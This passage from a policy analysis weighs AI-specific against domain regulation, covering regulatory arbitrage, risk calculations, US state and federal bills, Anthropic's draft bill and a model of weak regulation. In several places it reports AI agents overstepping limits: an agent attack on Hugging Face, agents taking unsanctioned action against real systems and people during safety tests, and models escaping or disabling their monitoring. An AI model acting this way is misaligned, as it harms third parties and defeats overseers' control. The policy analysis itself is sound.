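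Most of these people wanted a coding assistant and were not trying to evade anything, but the episode shows that an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to another model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* judges that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent 204 days after Anthropic released that model. Tighter chip controls might not have prevented this, because Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

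Foreign users can also lose access to substitutes. Chinese officials have met Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss barring foreigners from their leading models, according to a Reuters report cited by Forkast. Such a ban could stop future releases, but GLM-5.2 is already on computers around the world.

#### Changing the legal label

A company can also keep the same model and describe it differently. The AI Act's research exemption, for example, doesn't clearly exclude commercial work. Yew and colleagues predict that companies will classify product development as research, then let the results "leak" into products. Companies have already done something similar with data, taking datasets that researchers had collected for research only and using them in commercial products.

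The clearest documented case of a false research label comes from whaling. Japan killed hundreds of whales a year under a research exemption in an international treaty. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exemption. Courts can therefore reject a false research label, though in this case it took many years.

Yew and colleagues also expect companies to present some products as general-purpose models to avoid the duties on high-risk systems. A company could market a teaching program as a general assistant that happens to be useful in schools. They think this may already be happening, because AI companies sell products they call "general-purpose" to schools and universities. But a general assistant is useful to students, so the marketing alone doesn't prove that companies are trying to avoid those duties.

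The "internal" and "military" labels pose greater dangers, but there is less evidence that developers exploit them. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and companies routinely use new models internally before selling them, for good reasons such as finding faults. There is no public evidence that a company has kept a model internal to avoid the AI Act, and no known case of a developer relabelling a civilian model as military. A developer that did so would have to give up its civilian customers to keep the exemption, so the tactic is unattractive for a popular chatbot and more plausible for a specialised hacking agent.

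#### Changing the funding

Under the US research policy, a laboratory could move a banned experiment to an institute that receives no federal money. A scientist there could also buy DNA from a supplier that federal grantees may not use. These are predictions, because nobody has yet documented such a move. The research policy dates from July 2026 and the screening policy from November.

A funding rule can move research instead of stopping it if other people are willing to pay, as happened with stem cells. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Some universities then set up separate laboratories with private money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for the field. The scientists acted openly and lawfully, and many people thought the work was valuable. Fewer donors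 would want to pay for making a virus more dangerous, but a single willing donor would be enough to fund the work.

### Steps and substitutes

A simple calculation shows how much a gap matters. It builds on the risk chain that Wang and colleagues describe. Suppose someone planning a biological attack needs enough help from an AI model, the right materials, and success in producing the agent. If the steps are independent and the person makes one attempt, the chance of harm is

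P = model help × materials × production

The figures below are purely illustrative.

| Change | Model help | Materials | Production | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Access to materials halved | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One model blocked, equal substitute available | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| One model blocked, best substitute gives 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.012 |

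Halving access to materials halves the chance of harm whichever model the attacker uses. Blocking one model does not reduce that chance if an equally good one is available, and reduces it by 40% if the best substitute is clearly worse. Blocking would do better than halving access to materials only if the attacker's best substitute gave less than 0.25. That substitute might be a textbook or a helpful colleague rather than another AI model.

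This comparison is slightly unfair to rules about models, because materials have substitutes too. If one DNA supplier refuses an attacker's order, the attacker can try another. Screening would halve access only if enough suppliers took part, or if the attacker couldn't tell which suppliers don't screen.

The assumption of a single attempt makes every safeguard look better than it is. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

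1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 ≈ 18%

If a safeguard halves the chance that each attempt succeeds from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 10 independent attempts falls from about 18% to 10%. Over 100 attempts, it falls only from about 87% to 63%. This matters most in cyber, where an attacker may lose almost nothing when an attempt fails.

The steps may not be independent either. A good model might help someone find a careless supplier and fix mistakes in the laboratory, as well as explain the science. Suppose the 0.1 chance of successful production also depended on the blocked model, and falls to 0.05 with the substitute. The total then falls to 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.006, half the figure in the last row of the table. A rule that treats the model as affecting only one step could badly underestimate the effect of blocking it.

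The calculation is least useful for loss of control, which may need no physical step at all. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without buying any materials, so a screening rule could not have stopped them. Substitutes also work differently, because nobody has to choose between models for one of them to escape. Suppose two companies each run a model with an independent 0.02 chance of escaping in a given year. The chance that at least one escapes is

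1 − (1 − 0.02)^2 ≈ 0.04

Stopping one of them cuts this to 0.02, even if the other is equally capable. So a rival model's existence is a strong objection to some controls on misuse, but a much weaker one to containment rules for each developer.

### When overlap helps

Some systems are subject to too many rules rather than too few. A company that sells a leading closed model in Europe and the United States may have to assess the model's hacking skills for the EU's AI Office and, under SB 53, describe its approach to catastrophic risk. It may also agree to tests by the NSA and the Commerce Department. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so the company may be unable to reuse the results for the EU assessment. If thieves stole the model's weights, the company could have to report the theft under the AI Act and, if it ran a cloud service, under NIS2 as well.

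The overlap can also hurt customers. The Commerce Department used export law to restrict Fable 5 before the White House's voluntary process for the same kind of danger was ready, and customers everywhere lost access to the model for more than two weeks.

The case for keeping overlapping regimes is that any one of them can fail. Suppose each of two checks misses 30% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only

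0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

If both checks use the same test and make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 30%. Overlap is therefore most useful when the checks look at different things. A model evaluation and a DNA screen work well together, because a design that gets past the screening software may still come from a model whose developer noticed the danger. Three agencies asking a model similar questions about hacking give much less protection for the extra work.

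Older regimes can also fill the gap when a newer one changes or may not apply. After the United States repealed its export entry for model weights, the catch-all controls could still stop a company from knowingly sending weights to a weapons maker. California could sue over the Hugging Face attack under its nuisance law, even though the newer reporting law might not have applied.

Separate regimes also let governments experiment. Nobody yet knows whether compute, tested capability or company size is the best trigger for regulation, and governments that try different ones could learn from each other's mistakes. A single worldwide rule adopted in 2023 might have fixed the threshold at 10^26 operations everywhere, just as developers were learning to build capable models with less compute. But experiments invite arbitrage, since companies can move to the jurisdiction with the weakest rule. Yew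 and colleagues themselves accept that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation.

Neither benefit is guaranteed. The three state laws on frontier AI share one definition of a critical safety incident, so it was unclear under all three whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

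## How could AI-specific and domain rules be combined?

A government that wants both AI-specific and domain rules has to decide who tests new models, who can stop a release, where virologists and security specialists work, and how officials extend the rules to unforeseen dangers. Three designs differ on these points.

| Design | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Where the biological and cyber experts work | How officials add a new risk |
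|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI regulator | The regulator, or outside verifiers | The regulator | Mostly in the regulator, which must hire or borrow them | The regulator changes its standards |
| Domain agencies with a shared testing body | The shared body | Each agency, within its existing powers | In the agencies | An agency takes it on, or legislators assign it |
| Developer duties plus protective measures in each domain | The developer, checked by outside evaluators | An AI agency, on limited grounds | In the agencies that run the protective measures, with some in the AI agency | Legislators extend the developers' duties, and a domain agency prepares defences |

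The designs can overlap, since a country with a single regulator can still screen DNA orders. The choice between them matters most when specialists disagree about a model and someone has to make the final decision.

### California and New York

Any of these designs could include the duties that California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act place on large developers. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. When both laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the controversy over SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, had pushed state legislators away from liability and towards transparency.

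The RAISE Act shares SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Both laws also set the level of harm for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If 20 people each used the same model to poison five others, there would be 100 victims, but each incident would fall far below the threshold.

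A large developer must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on such published frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules. But the developer does its own testing, and neither state can stop a release. Both laws also leave out specialised models such as ESM3, because they define a "frontier model" as a type of foundation model, one designed for a wide range of tasks.

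### A single AI regulator

Three bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
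|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised bill | New bill, announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Meeting government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

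The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), comes closest to creating a single regulator that does everything itself. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally, so the Act would cover models that never reach the market. The EU AI Act covers such models only in some cases.

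The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would probably have a clearer claim for damages.

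The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, which puts the burden on the developer to satisfy officials before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could still block a model, but without binding standards they would have less to judge it against, and developers would find it harder to predict what officials would accept.

Federal legislators have quickly changed their minds about overriding state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft from June that would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The version introduced in July would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. By December, the revised bill left stronger state laws in place, but its Republican co-author, Jay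 Obernolte, was no longer a formal sponsor.

#### Specialised models

All three bills are about frontier AI, and Hashim and colleagues mention no separate trigger for biological tools in any of them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the June draft defined "foundation model" and "frontier model", the terms that keep ESM3 outside the state laws. If the final texts use similar definitions, none of the three would cover an open-weight model that designs proteins or genomes. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would not help much either, because a protein-design tool takes no actions of its own.

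Legislators could fix this by letting the regulator designate any model that shows a specified biological ability in tests, whatever its size or generality. The regulator would then need a way to find such models, many of which come from universities. It could reasonably start with RAND Europe's index of biological tools.

#### Finding the experts

A regulator in the Commerce Department would share a department with some specialists, at NIST, which sets the tests for DNA screening, and at the export-control bureau, which licenses exports of certain pathogens and hacking tools. But others work elsewhere, such as the NSA's specialists in the Defense Department and NIH's virologists in the health department. The new regulator would have to borrow such people or compete for them with AI companies that pay much more.

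A power to block releases depends on good testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore says the Commerce Department's testing centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

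A rough calculation supports that view. Suppose five companies each release six models a year, and each model takes 20 specialists a month to test. That comes to

5 × 6 × 20 = 600 person-months

or 50 full-time specialists. The June draft would have given the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, enough to pay 50 people very well and still buy a lot of computing. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding 50 people with the right skills. The number would rise if evaluators also had to test every version that a company uses internally.

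### Domain agencies with a shared testing body

A government could leave decisions with the agencies that already supervise medicines, banks and power grids, and give them a shared laboratory instead of creating a new regulator. Britain is fairly close to this design. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for several dangers, while existing regulators keep their powers. But the institute has no statutory mandate and can test only the models that companies choose to submit.

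Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that most countries without a leading AI developer also rely heavily on existing agencies. They collected 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills, containing 382 relevant provisions, from 20 jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026. The jurisdictions included the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya.

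Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a closely related category, such as generative AI. Most of these definitions appear in guidance and strategies, and only the EU, South Korea, Australia and Brazil have one in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model to trigger extra duties. South Korea's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and South Korea also requires the model to be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore have extra duties in the EU but no equivalent duties in South Korea.

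The other jurisdictions mostly use existing institutions. Of the 144 public bodies in the study, 113 existed before they took on AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. A quarter of the documents cover a single sector, most often finance or online services.

AI-specific guidance can work well when a financial regulator backs it with its existing power over licences. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI that is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Governments can also quickly extend existing duties to cover AI. India's cyber emergency team already required organisations to report certain incidents within six hours, and it added AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws to the list.

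The drawback is that an older duty usually still applies only to the kinds of events it was written for. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure with no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported to anyone. An agent that disables its own monitoring could easily be such a failure. South Korea has an AI statute, but the country's only provision on reporting serious AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

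These documents give little attention to severe risks. Of 127 prohibitions, Schwab and colleagues found one on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capability. But the study covered only rules aimed at general-purpose AI and excluded defence and national security, so these counts are weaker evidence of a gap than they seem. Ordinary laws against biological weapons and hacking still apply in these countries. The study also cannot show whether anyone obeys the documents' requirements.

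A more serious problem with this design is that the testers usually cannot act on their results. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. If the British institute found that a chatbot gave expert help with growing viruses, it could tell the health authorities, but those authorities have no obvious power to keep a chatbot off the market. Legislators would have to give some agency that power. They would also have to make an agency responsible for loss of control over AI, which no existing agency covers.

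A shared laboratory needs supervision too, because moving tests from companies to the government also moves some of the danger. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its capability tests. It recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs.

### Developer duties plus protective measures

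Anthropic, which such rules would regulate, proposed a two-part scheme in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first part would require developers of frontier models to test them, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The second part covers how society can prepare for threats that AI may accelerate, particularly biological and cyber ones.

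Protective measures such as DNA screening are a backstop for models that the developers' duties miss, including foreign and specialised ones. They offer much less protection against loss of control, which would depend mostly on the developers' duties. A weakness in those duties would therefore matter more for loss of control than for biological risk.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said it represented the June proposals. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack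 or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

These figures are close to California's, but SB 53 uses them to decide which risks a developer must plan for. They set a much higher bar when used as a condition for blocking a model. The word "imminent" is especially restrictive. Suppose evaluators concluded that publishing a model's weights would double the chance of a deliberate epidemic over the next ten years. That risk is foreseeable but hardly imminent, and nobody could recall the weights by the time it became imminent.

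Automated AI research is one of the four risks in Anthropic's June proposal but is missing from the three grounds for blocking a model. A developer could therefore hand its research to AI agents, and officials could not intervene until a model seemed likely to evade control and cause harm on that scale.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it may make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. He attributes the draft's weakness to Anthropic's business interests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting such orders after losing Fable 5 to one in June, though that episode is also a fair argument for a published standard. Legislators could keep the published standard but make it easier to meet, for example by allowing a short pause on weaker evidence and a longer one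 only after a hearing.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

If a design relies on domain agencies, policymakers have to decide which companies those agencies should regulate. A medical device agency, for instance, would naturally regulate the firm that turns a chatbot into a diagnostic tool, but not the chatbot's developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that regulating only that firm can make the product less safe.

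The model is a game between a general-purpose developer and a domain specialist that adapts the technology:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the technology to a safety level b0.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level b1. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of what it contributes. If the developer's share of the revenue is s, the profits are

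Developer: s × r × b1 − c0 × b0²

Specialist: (1 − s) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

where r is the revenue for each unit of safety, and c0 and c1 set the companies' costs. Suppose r, c0 and c1 are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will provide the full 0.49 to keep the product on sale. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and the final level of safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

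That is a small drop, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety unless it is so high that the companies give up. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, if both companies share in the revenue, there is always a weak rule on the specialist alone that lowers safety.

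Regulating both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without rules. A private promise would not achieve this, because once the developer had paid for its share, the specialist would earn more by doing less than agreed. In another example, with three specialists, a rule on the developer alone raises safety slightly in all three domains.

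The model leaves out a lot that matters for severe risks. It assumes that customers pay for safety, but few would pay extra to protect strangers from an epidemic. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly, that no rival developer competes on price, and that there are no attackers. The specialist can add safety but never remove it, whereas people who fine-tune an open-weight AI model can strip out its safeguards. The result is also not an argument against DNA screening, because a DNA supplier does not adapt the developer's AI model or share its revenue.

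It is a good reason to distrust one combination, in which domain agencies set light standards for firms that adapt models and nobody regulates the original developer. Nobody has tested whether the effect occurs in a real industry. A regulator could look for it by checking whether developers spend less on safety in sectors where their customers have legal duties.

### The costs of each design

**Duplicated duties.** A serious incident could already require several reports. New York will allow 72 hours and California generally allows 15 days, while the EU AI Act requires a report on the most advanced general-purpose models "without undue delay". The three federal bills leave stronger state laws in place, so they could add another report. Agencies could reduce this duplication by accepting the same form and sharing it, without any government giving up its powers.

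Overriding state laws would save more paperwork than letting states add to a federal minimum, but it would remove those laws as a fallback. In a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states go further. Given how slowly Congress has moved, the coalition has the better argument for now. States could repeal their laws once a strong federal one was working.

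**Legislatures are slow.** House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would start 18 months later, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, it would fall about 15-fold in those 18 months.

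A single regulator could add new risks to its remit faster than a legislature could, but it could also keep extending its own powers. One compromise would let it add risks temporarily, with each addition lapsing after a year or two unless legislators confirmed it. Domain agencies respond quickly when a new danger resembles an old one, as with India's six-hour reports, but slowly when no agency is responsible for it.

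Regulators can be captured, meaning that they come to favour the companies they supervise, and private evaluators have a more direct reason to do so. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold risky securities also paid for their ratings.

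In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification, argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That could work for common failures, because a verifier with a bad record would lose its reputation. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because a careless verifier might go decades without one. Having the government choose the verifier and charge the developer a fee would remove much of the verifier's conflict of interest. The question is urgent because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

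Government evaluators can be captured too, especially if they work inside a company for years and hope to be hired by it. Bank supervisors commonly rotate their examiners for this reason. Rotation is harder when only a few dozen people can do the job.

A central body staffed mainly by AI specialists could lack domain knowledge. It might test an AI model's biological skill with a multiple-choice exam, because exams are cheap and give a clear score. A virologist would be more likely to know which laboratory steps novices fail at. The regulator could avoid much of this problem by dividing the work as export licensing does. Health and cybersecurity agencies would write the tests in their own fields, while the regulator ran them and decided about releases. The regulator would have to write its own tests for loss of control.
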